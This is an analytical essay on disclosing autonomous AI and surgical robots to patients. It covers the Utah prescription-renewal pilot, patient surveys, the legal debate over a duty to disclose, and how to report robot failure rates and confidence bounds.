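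According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), Doctronic's physicians check the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before the renewals are sent, and the next 1,000 afterwards. The system then works alone and calls a clinician only when its own rules require it. The first phase is A2, and the second is already A3 because a doctor who reads a renewal after the system has sent it isn't authorising it. The 250th and 251st patients could request the same medicine on the same afternoon, but a doctor would review only the 250th request in time to stop the renewal. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported that the pilot was still in its first phase.

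The agreement requires Doctronic to give users its name and contact details, and to tell them that they are dealing with generative AI, how it will use their data and how to complain to the state. Users must acknowledge these disclosures before continuing. But the agreement does not require Doctronic to say whether a doctor will see the request before the prescription goes out, so those two patients could read identical disclosures. They couldn't tell from a doctor's name on the prescription either, because state regulators have agreed not to penalise clinicians whose only role in a renewal is as the named prescriber.

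### What surgical patients want to know

Wu and colleagues interviewed 50 adults who had recently had surgery at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, 23 of whom said their surgery had involved a robot. The interviews took place by video call between April and July 2025 and typically lasted 45 to 60 minutes. Interviewers described today's surgeon-controlled robots and the semi-autonomous ones in development. They then asked open-ended questions about the ethics of the new machines and had the patients rate their willingness on five-point scales.

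Overall, 56 per cent of respondents were "quite a bit" or "extremely" willing to have semi-autonomous surgery. The figure was 43 per cent (46 per cent in the study's abstract) when the question specified that the robot would control the instruments, and 14 per cent when it specified that the robot would control decisions that could create a disability. So some people would sign a consent form that mentions only "semi-autonomous robotic assistance" but refuse if they knew what the robot would control.

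The interviewers also asked patients which of 18 kinds of information they would need to make an informed decision. The most common choice was how the robot would be used (98 per cent), followed by the risk of unexpected complications (88 per cent) and the surgical team's experience of robot-assisted surgery (86 per cent). Fewer patients (74 per cent) chose the robot's "level of autonomy", and the same share wanted to know how the surgeon would fix a system failure. Some of those who didn't choose "level of autonomy" probably still care how much the robot decides, because "how the robot will be used" includes much of the same information in ordinary words. This is a good reason for surgeons to use ordinary words too.

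The study was small and limited to one hospital, and only about one in ten of the people invited took part. The interviewers' introduction also presented several benefits of semi-autonomous surgery, which may have made people more willing. But the same patients answered both questions after hearing it, so it doesn't easily explain the gap between 43 and 14 per cent. That gap is fairly direct evidence that the level of autonomy is a material fact, at least when the machine makes decisions with permanent consequences. It doesn't establish whether doctors have a duty to disclose the level of autonomy.

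Patients may care less about whether a robot is involved at all. For *Patient perception of robotic-assisted spine surgery*, Watkins, Skaggs and Mikhail (2026) surveyed 116 spine patients at Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles, asking them to choose between two otherwise identical operations by surgeons they trusted, one with a robot and one without. Seventy-three per cent had no preference. These robots mainly help surgeons plan an operation and line up screws, so neither option involved much machine autonomy.

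However, many of them may have thought they were. When asked how much of the surgery "can be performed by the robot", 60 answered most of it and 20 answered all of it, together 69 per cent. Watkins and colleagues point out that "performed" could mean physical help or independent decision-making, and the survey didn't distinguish them. A patient who pictured a surgeon steering a mechanical arm could truthfully have answered "most". The question was also about what a robot can do, rather than what it would do in the patient's own operation, and the lowest available answer was "some". We therefore can't tell from the 69 per cent how many patients believed the robot would be in charge.

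Patients learn little from the words "robotic surgery". Of the 15 survey respondents who had already had a robot-assisted operation, three were unsure whether their surgeon had used a robot. The respondents were also well educated, and 72 per cent had at least a bachelor's degree. A patient who overestimates the robot may worry about a machine that never acts alone, or may pay too little attention to the skill of the surgeon who is operating. Surgeons therefore have reason to explain the robot's role even at Level 0. Watkins and colleagues recommend that they explain what the system does and doesn't do, who remains in control and what the non-robotic alternatives are, and then ask the patient to describe those roles back.

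### Whether the supervisor can actually help

All 50 of the Vanderbilt patients expected their surgeon to be in the room, even if the robot did the work. A Gallup poll reported in *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* (Vaidya, 2026) also found that human oversight is what makes AI decisions attractive to patients. A promise that "a surgeon will supervise throughout" is therefore likely to win patients' agreement, so they should know how much that supervision would protect them.

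One Vanderbilt patient worried about a glitch that "might make it too late for the surgeon to correct". Suppose the tip of an instrument moves at two millimetres a second, and the surgeon needs one second to notice a mistake and press the stop pedal. If the nearest tissue it must not touch is one millimetre away, the tip will injure that tissue before the surgeon can stop the robot, even though the surgeon is free to press the pedal at any time. At half a millimetre a second, the tip would move only half a millimetre before the surgeon stopped it, so it wouldn't reach the tissue.

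In *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care* (2026), Liu and Liu argue that hospitals should assign human control where intervention can affect the outcome, and that a robot's permission to act should depend on both its competence and how recoverable its failures are. A failure is recoverable if the possible damage is limited and someone can detect the failure, interrupt the action, and reverse the harm or compensate for it clinically. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* reaches a similar conclusion about software, that human oversight is most meaningful before an irreversible action and least meaningful as a nominal final check.

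Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes draft Utah legislation from November 2026 that would define meaningful review. A clinician would have to evaluate the specific output for the specific person before it reaches her, and have the authority to change or reject it. Checking a sample, checking afterwards or confirming only that the system ran wouldn't count. The draft also excludes review by a clinician who has too many outputs to check, too little time or too little information, and any arrangement in which the output goes ahead unless the clinician stops it.

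The last exclusion describes the supervised cataract step exactly. The exclusion seems too strict for surgery, where nobody could approve each tiny movement and a watching surgeon can prevent some injuries if the robot is slow enough. But it rightly distinguishes watching from approving, and a patient who hears "supervised" may well imagine the surgeon approving the robot's actions.

Supervisors also have to stay alert. In *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues (2026) describe automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. It can lead a surgeon to accept a plausible but wrong output, and a long run of successes presumably makes the bias worse. Hashimoto and colleagues think patients must understand how the surgeon and the machine divide the work and the responsibility, and that the surgeon should also explain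 how he can override the system and what training and experience he has with it.

Taking over from a robot can be harder than doing the whole step by hand, because the surgeon may have to deal with a problem that has already started. Some Vanderbilt patients feared that surgeons who relied on robots would lose the skill to finish without them. Wu and colleagues think this fear is justified and cite a colonoscopy study in which doctors who had used AI became worse at finding growths without it. Patients should therefore be told who would take over, by what method, and how recently that person has practised.

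### A sample disclosure

Here is what the cataract surgeon might say about a robot that makes one opening by itself. The details and numbers are invented. He would still have to cover the failure rate, the other risks and what is new about the technique.

> "I'll be using a robot for your operation. It moves only when I move the controls, except during one step. To reach the cloudy lens, we need a round opening in the thin membrane around it, and the robot will make that opening by itself. I decide the size and position beforehand, and it won't start until I tell it to. After that it works out its own movements, and I don't approve them one by one. I'll be watching through the microscope the whole time, and I won't be looking after anyone else. If I see a problem, I can stop the robot in about a second. It moves slowly, so that is usually soon enough, but a tear in the membrane can spread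 faster than I can react, and stopping the robot wouldn't repair it. If I stop the robot, or it stops itself, it will hold still while I take the instruments out, and then I'll finish by hand. I've done this step by hand about 2,000 times, most recently last week. I've taken over from this robot 20 times in practice sessions and once in a real operation. I can also do this step by hand from the start. If you'd prefer that, it won't affect the rest of your care. Before you decide, could you tell me in your own words which part the robot does alone, and what I'll be doing at the time?"

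This explanation takes about two minutes. It describes Level 2 autonomy for the opening without mentioning levels, which would mean nothing to most patients. The surgeon can also check it against each software update. If a new version proposes the size of the opening and he only approves it, the step has moved to Level 3 and "I decide the size and position beforehand" is no longer true.

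## Is there a duty to tell people that a machine is deciding?

Patients may care how much a machine decides, as the Vanderbilt interviews suggest, but doctors don't have a duty to mention everything their patients care about. Anyone who thinks doctors must disclose a machine's role has to explain why, and how much the machine must do before the duty begins. Lawyers and ethicists have debated this mainly with advisory software in mind, and some of their arguments fail when the machine acts alone.

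### Nonhuman judgment as a material fact

A doctor tells a patient that her MRI scan shows no tumour, and signs the report. Weeks later the patient discovers that an algorithm, which the doctor never mentioned, had ruled out cancer. Rodriguez (2026), in *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose*, uses this example to argue that doctors should have to tell patients when AI has shaped a diagnosis. Radiologists already use systems that sort scans by urgency, flag suspected abnormalities and supply a first impression. The argument has roughly three premises:

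1. Doctors must tell patients whatever a reasonable patient would consider significant.
2. A reasonable patient considers it significant who made the judgments behind her care.
3. Some AI systems contribute so much to those judgments that they count among those who made them.

If these claims are true, doctors must tell a patient that a machine assessed her scan, even when the machine is as accurate as a radiologist.

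Rodriguez proposes an Algorithmic Disclosure Rule, under which a doctor must tell the patient about an AI system once it goes from being a background tool to a "meaningful participant" in a judgment about diagnosis or treatment. The rule requires notice but not permission. The doctor wouldn't have to explain how the system works, let the patient veto its use or offer care without it. A patient who objects could refuse the treatment or find another doctor.

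### The surgeon-substitution cases

Rodriguez compares AI to substitute surgeons, trainees and outside specialists who read scans for a hospital, to show that patients are entitled to know who makes a medical judgment. The law on substitute surgeons is the most developed, and the leading ruling is the Supreme Court of New Jersey's *Perna v. Pirozzi* (1983). Thomas Perna, who needed surgery for kidney stones, said he had asked for Dr Pirozzi to perform it, and Pirozzi's name was on the consent form. But Pirozzi's medical group decided just before each operation which of its doctors would perform it. Two colleagues who did not know what the form said operated while Pirozzi was off duty. The court allowed a claim of battery against them and a claim against Pirozzi for breaching his duty to his patient. The judges wrote that a patient "has the right to know who will operate".

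*Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Cohen, 2020) discusses two later cases that come closer to a robot performing part of an operation. In *Hurley v. Kirk*, the Supreme Court of Oklahoma required surgeons to get consent before a non-doctor performs significant parts of an operation and so exposes the patient to a heightened risk. In *Grabowski v. Quigley*, another doctor began a back operation before the surgeon the patient had chosen arrived and took over. A Pennsylvania court let the patient sue for battery, and noted that unauthorised touching entitles a patient to nominal damages even if it does no harm.

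Other rulings limit the precedent. *Surgery by an Unauthorized Surgeon as a Battery* (Lundmark, 1996) defined "ghost surgery" as surgery by a surgeon to whom the patient has not consented. New Jersey's highest court cited that definition in a 2002 case about a surgeon who had allegedly exaggerated his experience. The court found that *Perna* did not help the patient, because the surgeon had done the operation himself. In *Walter Starozytnyk et al. v. Dr. Steven M. Reich*, the trial judge ruled against a patient who got the surgeon he had chosen but not the assistant he expected, and who had no proof that the change had injured him.

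Cohen thinks the comparison with AI is strongest when the machine replaces the doctor completely or the doctor automatically adopts its recommendations. It is weaker when the machine only advises, since patients expect a particular person to operate but don't expect that person to reason alone. Some American states also limit the legal duty to surgery and other invasive procedures, which is a difficulty for Rodriguez, whose main example is radiology.

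The precedents also give patients more than Rodriguez's rule would. Perna was entitled to refuse a substitute, and *Substitution of Surgeon* (2022), part of the American Medical Association's ethical code, gives patients the same choice. So if an AI system is like a substitute surgeon, telling the patient about it isn't enough. If the comparison fails, the cases are weaker support for telling her at all. Rodriguez could reply that a system that shares in a judgment calls for a weaker duty than one that takes it over. This seems right, but then the rule is too weak for systems that take over.

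### Hatherley's four objections

Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, argues that doctors have no duty to tell patients they use it. He reconstructs four arguments for disclosure and finds all of them unconvincing. He asks whether doctors do something wrong by not disclosing the software that informs their judgment, and leaves open whether disclosure would be more prudent. His argument is limited to decision-support systems that stop learning before doctors use them, and excludes surgical robots.

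**Risk.** Medical AI can perform badly in a new hospital, work less well for some ethnic groups or give wrong results when an attacker feeds it doctored images. Patients have a right to choose whether to accept substantial risks, so doctors should disclose them. Hatherley replies that the main danger from doctored images is insurance fraud. He argues that hospitals should restrict or avoid an unreliable system rather than ask patients to accept the danger. He also sees a double standard in requiring doctors to disclose an algorithm's biases but not their own.

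He is right that a warning doesn't excuse a bad system. But a system can be safe enough to use and still carry a risk that patients would want to know about, as Jerry Canterbury's back operation did. On the double standard, Bridges (2024) argues that doctors should disclose their reliance on AI that is likely to encode racial inequities, and a reviewer for Jotwell observes that the same reasoning applies to medical care generally. Doctors could therefore treat the AI's bias and their own alike by being more open about their own.

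The philosophers Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argue that patients have a right to refuse diagnosis and treatment planning by AI, which they can exercise only if they know AI is involved. The weak form of this right covers only diagnosis or planning done entirely by AI, so anyone arguing for disclosure when AI merely supports a doctor's decision would have to rely on the strong form, which covers any involvement of AI. Ploug and Holm base the right on a more general right to act on rational concerns about the future, such as the possibility that a few companies will monopolise diagnosis. Hatherley objects that patients also have rational concerns about managed care, the American system in which insurers control costs, but have no right to opt out of it. As AI becomes part of ordinary scanners, hospitals would also have to maintain a second set of equipment for patients who refused it.

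The cost is a good reason not to promise everyone care without AI, but it doesn't justify failing to tell patients about the AI. A patient who knows can go elsewhere even if her hospital has no alternative. Hatherley's argument also doesn't count against the weak right, which is the one that applies when a machine acts without a clinician.

On the materiality view, doctors must disclose their use of AI because it would change many patients' decisions. Hatherley first responds with Cohen's comparison of AI to the other inputs to a doctor's reasoning, such as half-remembered lectures, journal articles and the last thirty patients. Nobody expects doctors to list these. A participant in the focus groups for *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence* made a similar point by asking whether surgeons need permission to use specific types of suture.

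Cohen considers whether a doctor who uses AI is like one who consults a Magic 8-Ball, a toy that answers questions at random. A patient would surely want to know if a doctor was using the toy. But a doctor can have good reasons to trust an AI whose workings she can't explain, just as she trusts approved drugs without having read the trials. So the case for telling the patient about the AI is strongest when the doctor lacks those reasons, or when the AI has an outsized role in the decision.

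Hatherley also denies that patients' preferences can settle what doctors must disclose. In a homophobic society, many patients might change their minds on learning that their doctor was gay, but the doctor would still have no duty to tell them. Hatherley adds that avoiding algorithms even when they outperform humans is irrational, so a "reasonable patient" wouldn't do it.

The homophobia example shows that a survey alone can't establish a duty. But unlike a doctor's sexuality, the division of work between doctor and machine is part of the treatment. Some participants in *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence* seem to have had this in mind. They wanted to know about AI in surgery, diagnosis and monitoring but didn't mind if nobody told them about its use in scheduling. Also, avoiding a better algorithm is irrational only if the patient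 has evidence that it is better, and she can't weigh that evidence if she doesn't know about the algorithm.

One argument for disclosure is that AI can threaten patients' autonomy. A system may have values built into it that the patient doesn't share. Hatherley's examples include IBM's Watson for Oncology, which favours prolonging life over preserving its quality. Some systems are also opaque, so a doctor asked to explain a diagnosis might have to answer that "the AI said so". Hatherley replies that textbooks contain values too, and that telling patients about an opaque system doesn't make it easier to explain. He thinks the threat to autonomy is negligible as long as the doctor knows what values are built into the system and still discusses the options with the patient.

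That depends on the doctor feeling free to disagree. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports research suggesting that doctors who disagree with AI could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. A doctor who knows this may follow an AI recommendation she would otherwise have questioned, and her patient would then have good reason to ask whether the recommendation came from her or the AI.

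### Pruski's supervised robot

Pruski (2024), in *AI-Enhanced Healthcare*, goes further than Hatherley because he includes machines that perform surgery. He argues that AI in Britain's National Health Service needs no new kind of consent. Under *Montgomery*, doctors must disclose material risks and reasonable alternatives, so he thinks using a robot matters only if it changes the risks. Surgeons don't ask permission for each instrument. If a surgeon uses a robot for keyhole surgery, she has to mention open surgery as an alternative, but not keyhole surgery without the robot.

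Pruski then imagines a robot that removes prostates by itself while a surgeon watches in case it malfunctions. The surgeon has no meaningful input, the robot does at least as well as a human, and such operations have become common. He compares this to a blood test. Laboratories use automated analysers without telling patients, and a patient who demanded that a scientist do the analysis by hand would seem odd. Regulators protect patients by checking the equipment and the laboratory. On this view, the robot performs the same keyhole operation as before, so using it requires no separate consent.

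One of Pruski's own examples counts against him. If a surgeon let a skilled vet perform an operation, the vet might be liable for battery even if it went perfectly, because the patient had agreed to treatment by a qualified practitioner. Equal risk therefore isn't enough. Pruski expects that medical AI may acquire a status that justifies its use without explicit consent, much as a licence does for a doctor. That could answer the vet problem, but then the justification would be the robot's official status and not the level of risk he relies on.

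The blood test is also a poor match for surgery. An analyser works on a sample outside the patient's body, and a laboratory can often repeat a doubtful test, whereas the robot cuts the patient. Even if a robot and a surgeon have the same overall complication rate, their operations can go wrong in different ways, and someone might reasonably prefer the dangers of a tired surgeon to those of a machine that nobody can stop in time.

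Pruski's point about ubiquity is stronger. Robinson's ruling in *Canterbury* excused doctors from mentioning dangers that everyone knows about, and a robot's role could become common knowledge too. But doctors can adopt a technology long before their patients notice. *Disclosure Without Control* (Ashoo, 2026) compares two American surveys from 2026. In one, 81 per cent of physicians used AI in their practices, although this included 9 per cent who weren't sure which uses applied to them. In the other, only 16 per cent of adults said that their healthcare providers had ever used AI in their care, and 46 per cent didn't know.

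For now, Pruski advises doctors to mention AI that plays a substantial part in diagnosis or treatment, because patients may not think to ask. He also accepts that current law requires disclosure where human input is only nominal, though he expects this requirement to become excessive. In *Materiality and practicality* (2024), a reply to Hatherley, he suggests that in a democracy most people's wish to be told might be reason enough to make disclosure mandatory.

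### Consent, notice or neither

Rose and Shapiro (2024), in *An Ethically Supported Framework for Determining Patient Notification and Informed Consent Practices*, don't look for one answer that fits every tool. They sort tools into those that need formal consent, those that need only notice and those that need neither. According to Ohio University's *Heritage College of Osteopathic Medicine researcher tackles ethics of AI* (2024), they score each tool on five factors:

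- how independently it makes decisions
- how far it departs from established practice
- whether it interacts directly with patients
- how much risk it adds
- how hard it would be to notify patients or get their consent

Rose told the journalist Stacey Kusterbeck that patients may not need to be told about a tool that doesn't change their care. When a tool makes decisions independently of humans, she wants doctors to get informed consent beforehand. *Artificial intelligence in trauma care* summarises the framework as requiring only notice for supportive tools that keep a clinician in the loop.

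A graded duty fits the way people think about medicine generally, since nobody expects the same conversation before a blood pressure reading and a heart operation. The problem is the last factor, the effort of asking the patient. The other four concern what she has at stake, while this effort burdens the hospital or, at most, tries her patience. That burden can reasonably decide whether a hospital mentions a minor tool, but it shouldn't excuse a surgeon from asking before a robot cuts someone. If a high burden could offset a high risk in the score, a busy hospital would be tempted to use it as that excuse.

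Shaw, Lorenzini and colleagues, in *When and what patients need to know about AI in clinical care*, use a simpler test, under which doctors need specific consent if AI makes a decision but generally don't if it only supports one. Doctors don't need specific consent to use a monitor that shows how deeply an anaesthetised patient is sleeping, but they do need it for a system that uses the reading to set the dose. Shaw and colleagues don't count simple "if A, then do B" rules as AI decision-making.

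One of their examples shows why a doctor's signature doesn't establish who made the decision. Some software examines a normal heart trace and predicts atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. The doctor may then prescribe blood thinners for life, which increase the risk of bleeding, although she has never seen the abnormal rhythm. Shaw and colleagues require consent here because the doctor has to rely on a prediction she can't verify.

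### A sorted scan, a diagnosis and an incision

The table shows how these views apply to a tool that sorts a radiologist's queue, a system that diagnoses eye disease by itself, and the robot that makes one opening in a cataract operation.

| View | Sorts the queue | Diagnoses alone | Cuts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rodriguez | Notice, if it meaningfully shapes the reading | Notice | At least notice |
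| Hatherley | No duty | Outside his argument | Outside his argument |
| Pruski | No duty unless the patient asks | Disclose for now | Disclose for now |
| Rose and Shapiro | Probably neither consent nor notice | Consent | Consent |
| Shaw and colleagues | No specific consent | Specific consent | Specific consent |

Everyone whose argument covers autonomous systems thinks doctors should disclose them to patients today. They disagree mostly about advisory tools and about what will happen once autonomous systems are routine.

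Sorting scans can still hurt someone. Suppose a radiologist reads ten scans an hour, and the tool misses a small bleed and moves that scan from fifth place to fiftieth. She will reach it four and a half hours later. But telling the patient about the tool gives the patient few options, because she can't easily leave a queue that includes everyone else. Bioethics Today's *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* makes this point about automated sepsis warnings, which neither patients nor clinicians can typically opt out of. Hatherley's objections are persuasive in this case. The patient needs the hospital to test the tool, and the hospital probably owes her no disclosure beyond a general notice that it uses such software.

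The answer changes if the tool also supplies a first impression that radiologists tend to follow. A hospital could find out whether the tool is a "meaningful participant" in Rodriguez's sense by having radiologists read some of the scans without it and counting how often their conclusions differ from those reached with it. If nobody reads the scans that the tool marks as normal, it is diagnosing those patients rather than just sorting their scans.

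IDx-DR, a retinal screening system, diagnoses patients autonomously. According to Cohen, it either refers the patient to an eye specialist or tells her to return for another screening in twelve months. A specialist can catch a mistaken referral, but a patient whose disease the system misses may hear nothing more for a year. Patients therefore need to know that no clinician will look at their photographs if the result is negative.

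Cohen's comparison with lectures and journal articles doesn't apply to IDx-DR, because its result doesn't feed into a doctor's reasoning. A doctor also can't adjust for the values built into the system, such as how many missed cases its makers were willing to accept to avoid false alarms. Hatherley's demand for prior testing still applies, and regulators reviewed a trial with 900 participants before authorising IDx-DR. But a patient with a family history of blindness might still prefer an examination by a specialist. Telling her in one sentence before the photograph that a machine will make the diagnosis would let her choose, and a separate form seems unnecessary for a test she is free to decline. In states that limit consent law to invasive procedures, she may have a moral right to be told but no legal right to sue if she isn't.

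The robotic incision is closest to the surgeon-substitution cases, although those cases don't all support the same answer. Suppose the cataract surgeon never mentions the robot, and it makes the incision perfectly. *Hurley* concerned a heightened risk, so it is little help to the patient if the robot is as safe as the surgeon. *Grabowski* helps her more, because the patient there could sue over harmless touching. The surgeon would answer that he was present throughout, that nobody operated in his place, and that the robot is an instrument like a scalpel.

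A robot that copies the surgeon's hand can fairly be described as his instrument. That description is much less convincing when the robot works out its own movements, because the surgeon then isn't performing that step with any instrument. The patient agreed to surgery by him, and she isn't getting it while the robot makes the opening. Under the AMA code, surgeons should already tell patients whether other professionals will take part and whether they will be personally supervised. It would be strange if patients were entitled to hear about a supervised trainee but not about a supervised machine. A patient who feels strongly could also get the surgeon to agree to make the opening by hand. In *Lenox Dingle, M.D. v. Deborah M. Belin* (2000), the Court of Appeals of Maryland recognised that a surgeon who doesn't operate in the manner agreed may be liable for breach of contract.

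The cost of keeping alternatives available is the objection to disclosure that applies best to surgery. Once surgeons are out of practice at making these openings by hand, a hospital may have no one to offer in place of the robot. The surgeon should still tell the patient about the robot. The patient can then accept it, travel to find someone who will make the openings by hand, or live with the cataract for now.

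## How to disclose a failure rate

After telling the cataract patient what the robot will do on its own, the surgeon still has to tell her how often it goes wrong. Suppose he says it has "a failure rate of 1 per cent". She may think this means that one patient in 100 loses some sight, when the manufacturer meant that in one operation in 100 the robot stopped itself and the surgeon finished by hand, with no harm to the patient. The figure might also count failures per cut rather than per patient, or come from tests on plastic eyes.

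A patient deciding whether to let a robot make a surgical opening needs to know which failure the rate counts, how badly that failure hurts people, and how many uses, which patients and hospitals, and which software version the figure comes from. She also needs the same figure for the alternative, which in her case is her surgeon making the opening by hand. If the robot tears the membrane in 1 per cent of operations, she has a reason to accept it if her surgeon tears the membrane in 3 per cent, and a reason to refuse it if her surgeon does so in 0.3 per cent.

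When a surgeon supervises the robot, it is harder to choose which failures to count. If the robot goes wrong in 5 per cent of operations and the surgeon rescues nine out of ten of those, the patient's risk of injury is 0.5 per cent. That risk depends on how good the surgeon is at rescues as well as on the robot's 5 per cent failure rate.

The unit also matters, because a low failure rate per step can mean a much higher one per operation. If a robot performs each of 17 steps correctly 99 per cent of the time and cannot recover from a mistake, it will get through all 17 in only 84 per cent of operations. An average over different tasks can be just as misleading. *Language-Conditioned Behavioral Cloning for Autonomous Endoscope Guidance* (2026) reports tests of a robot that moves a surgical camera on spoken instructions, with ten attempts at each of six tasks. The robot succeeded in 51 of the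 60 attempts, or 85 per cent, but it never failed at three of the tasks and failed half the time at levelling the horizon.

### Eight pig gallbladders

To remove a gallbladder, a surgeon has to clip and cut the duct that drains it and the artery that supplies it. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a robot to do this on organs taken from pigs. One program uses camera images to select an instruction in words, such as "move the left gripper closer to me", and a second turns the instruction into movement. The team tested the robot on eight gallbladders that were not used in training. It completed the clipping and cutting on all eight without human intervention, a success rate of 100 per cent.

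This result was impressive, but it covers only part of an operation. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, deeplearning.ai's account of the experiment, notes that people loaded the clips and changed the tools, and that the robot did not have to deal with bleeding or breathing. In a preliminary comparison with an expert surgeon, the robot moved more smoothly but took nearly 41 per cent longer. That comparison doesn't show which would injure fewer patients.

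The choice of organs also matters. For the training recordings described in *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026), people first dissected each organ until both tubes were clearly visible, and the team excluded about 10 per cent of organs because of abnormal anatomy, such as an artery that crossed the duct. If the team chose the eight test organs in the same way, the 100 per cent result provides no evidence about patients with unusual anatomy, who are presumably most at risk of having the wrong tube cut.

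"Eight out of eight" also leaves out mistakes that the robot corrected. Videos on the project's web page, *SRT-H* (2025), show the clip applier reaching for both tubes at once, and overshooting its target, before the robot corrected itself. It's reasonable to count these operations as successes, but a patient might still want to know how often such mistakes happen, because a correction that comes in time on a motionless organ could come too late in a living body.

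A different team, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), has since reported in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* that its robot removed the appendix from three of four live rabbits. The surgeon had to tell the robot which phase of the operation it was in, because the program meant to recognise the phase failed completely with the endoscope they were using. Someone told only "three out of four" would not learn that the robot needed this help or that part of the system had failed.

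### What a perfect record can establish

A robot that fails in one operation in ten has a 43 per cent chance of getting through eight without a failure (0.9 multiplied by itself eight times). Eight successes are therefore poor evidence that a robot fails less often than that. To work out how high the true rate could be, let *p* be the chance of failure in each operation. If the operations are independent, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians conventionally look for the value of *p* at which a perfect record would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring. For eight operations:

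(1 − *p*)⁸ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/8) ≈ 0.31

Zero failures in eight patients is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true failure rate of up to about 31 per cent. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the formula for any sample size *n*. For larger samples with no failures, dividing three by the number of patients approximates this upper limit. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends this shortcut, called the rule of three, for samples above 30.

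| Operations without a failure | Highest failure rate still compatible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Showing that an injury is rare therefore takes a long record. In the large analysis of keyhole gallbladder surgery by Pucher and colleagues, surgeons had reduced bile duct injuries to 0.22 per cent of operations. A robot would need about 1,360 consecutive operations without such an injury before anyone could conclude, with the same confidence, that its rate was lower.

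A patient who hears "up to 31 per cent" may mistake the upper bound for an estimate and believe that the robot fails in nearly a third of operations. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, warns that the rule of three can make unobserved harms seem more frequent than they are. The surgeon can prevent this misunderstanding by giving the count before the bound and explaining that the bound is high because the record is short.

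A count of zero also depends on how hard anyone looked for harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* suggests asking how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients the researchers followed, and for how long. A clinic that examines its cataract patients only on the day after surgery will miss any retina that detaches a month later.

### Whose risk the figure describes

Suppose the robot has a long record, and our patient is 78, has diabetes and has unusually small pupils. The surgeon could quote its failure rate for all patients, for people over 75, for people with diabetes, or for people with small pupils. These rates may all be accurate and still differ. He could look for past patients who share all three features with her, but there might be only four.

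Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. Burri (2022), in *Conceptualising morally permissible risk imposition without quantified individual risks*, gives an example. Suppose dog walkers in your country cause one serious accident in every million hours of walking, and you are about to walk your pit bull for an hour. Your chance of causing an accident is one in a million if you are compared with all dog walkers, but it may differ if you are compared with people who walk dangerous breeds or with experienced owners of pit bulls. Nobody has found a generally accepted way to choose the right comparison.

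Burri is more concerned that we may lack data even when we know which features matter. Faustus's breed, his good temper, his leash and the crowded streets all plausibly affect the risk, but there may be data on only one of them. If you multiplied the risk by ten for the breed and divided it by five for your experience, you would be making those numbers up. She concludes that a careful reasoner would often decline to put a number on the individual case.

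Burri is writing about whether it is permissible to put other people at risk, but surgeons have the same difficulty when they explain risks. Our surgeon has no basis for turning a general rate of 1 per cent into "about 2 per cent for you". He can give the general rate, describe the people it comes from, and tell the patient which of her features probably make her risk higher or lower. Burri points out that an average can serve as an upper limit for someone whose relevant features all reduce the risk, such as an experienced handler who walks a friendly Labrador on a leash in the countryside. The surgeon could likewise tell a patient with wide pupils and otherwise healthy eyes that her risk is probably no higher than average. If some features raise the risk and others lower it, the average sets no limit in either direction.

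An average can hide large differences between patients. Suppose the robot has failed in 10 of 1,000 operations, or 1 per cent, with three failures among the 900 patients with ordinary pupils and seven among the 100 with small pupils. The failure rates for the two groups are then 0.3 per cent and 7 per cent, so quoting 1 per cent would mislead nearly everyone, and our patient most of all. A record with no failures can also hide such differences. If the robot has had no failures in 300 operations but only 20 of those patients had small pupils, the upper bound on the failure rate for patients with small pupils, like ours, is about 14 per cent.

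### Old versions and shared faults

Suppose version 4 of the robot's software has completed 300 operations without a failure and version 5 has completed eight. A manufacturer might advertise 308 operations without a failure, but if the update changed how the robot chooses its movements, the upper bound on version 5's failure rate is 31 per cent, based on its eight operations alone. The older record is still some evidence about version 5 if engineers can show that the update didn't change the relevant part of the software. Otherwise the surgeon should give the two records separately. *EndoRSI* (2026) repeatedly improved a robot that steers an endoscope through pigs' windpipes and tested fixed, numbered generations of it, so it is at least clear which generation each result belongs to.

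A failure rate can also go out of date when the software stays the same. The rabbit experiment had problems with an endoscope. A surgical robot's results are hard to reproduce partly because generations of robot differ and because it is difficult to place the arms and camera in the same position twice (Zbinden, Nelson and colleagues, 2025, *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK*). A hospital that buys new cameras may therefore need a new failure rate.

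The formula for the upper bound assumes that each operation is an independent test, but operations by machines often aren't independent. The *EndoRSI* researchers made seven attempts on each windpipe with each version, but counted only the windpipes as independent cases, since a difficult windpipe could affect all seven attempts. The problem is much larger for robots that run the same software.

Imagine that surgeons fail in 1 per cent of operations, each time for an unrelated reason. Robots around the country do ten operations a day in total and also fail in 1 per cent, but always for the same reason: they download a calibration file every morning, and on one day in 100 the file is wrong and all ten operations fail. Over 500 operations, the surgeons would have less than a 1 per cent chance of a perfect record, but the robots would have a 61 per cent chance, because their 500 operations amount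 to only 50 independent tests, one for each day. A perfect record would therefore put the upper bound on the robots' failure rate at about 6 per cent instead of 0.6.

Human errors can also be correlated, since surgeons who trained under the same teacher may have picked up the same bad habit, but they don't all acquire it overnight. The patient's surgeon needs to know that a robot's record may be weaker evidence than its size suggests, but doesn't need to explain correlation to her. The risk of repeated errors also matters if she is having both eyes done, because a software fault could damage the second eye in the same way as the first.

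### When nobody knows the rate

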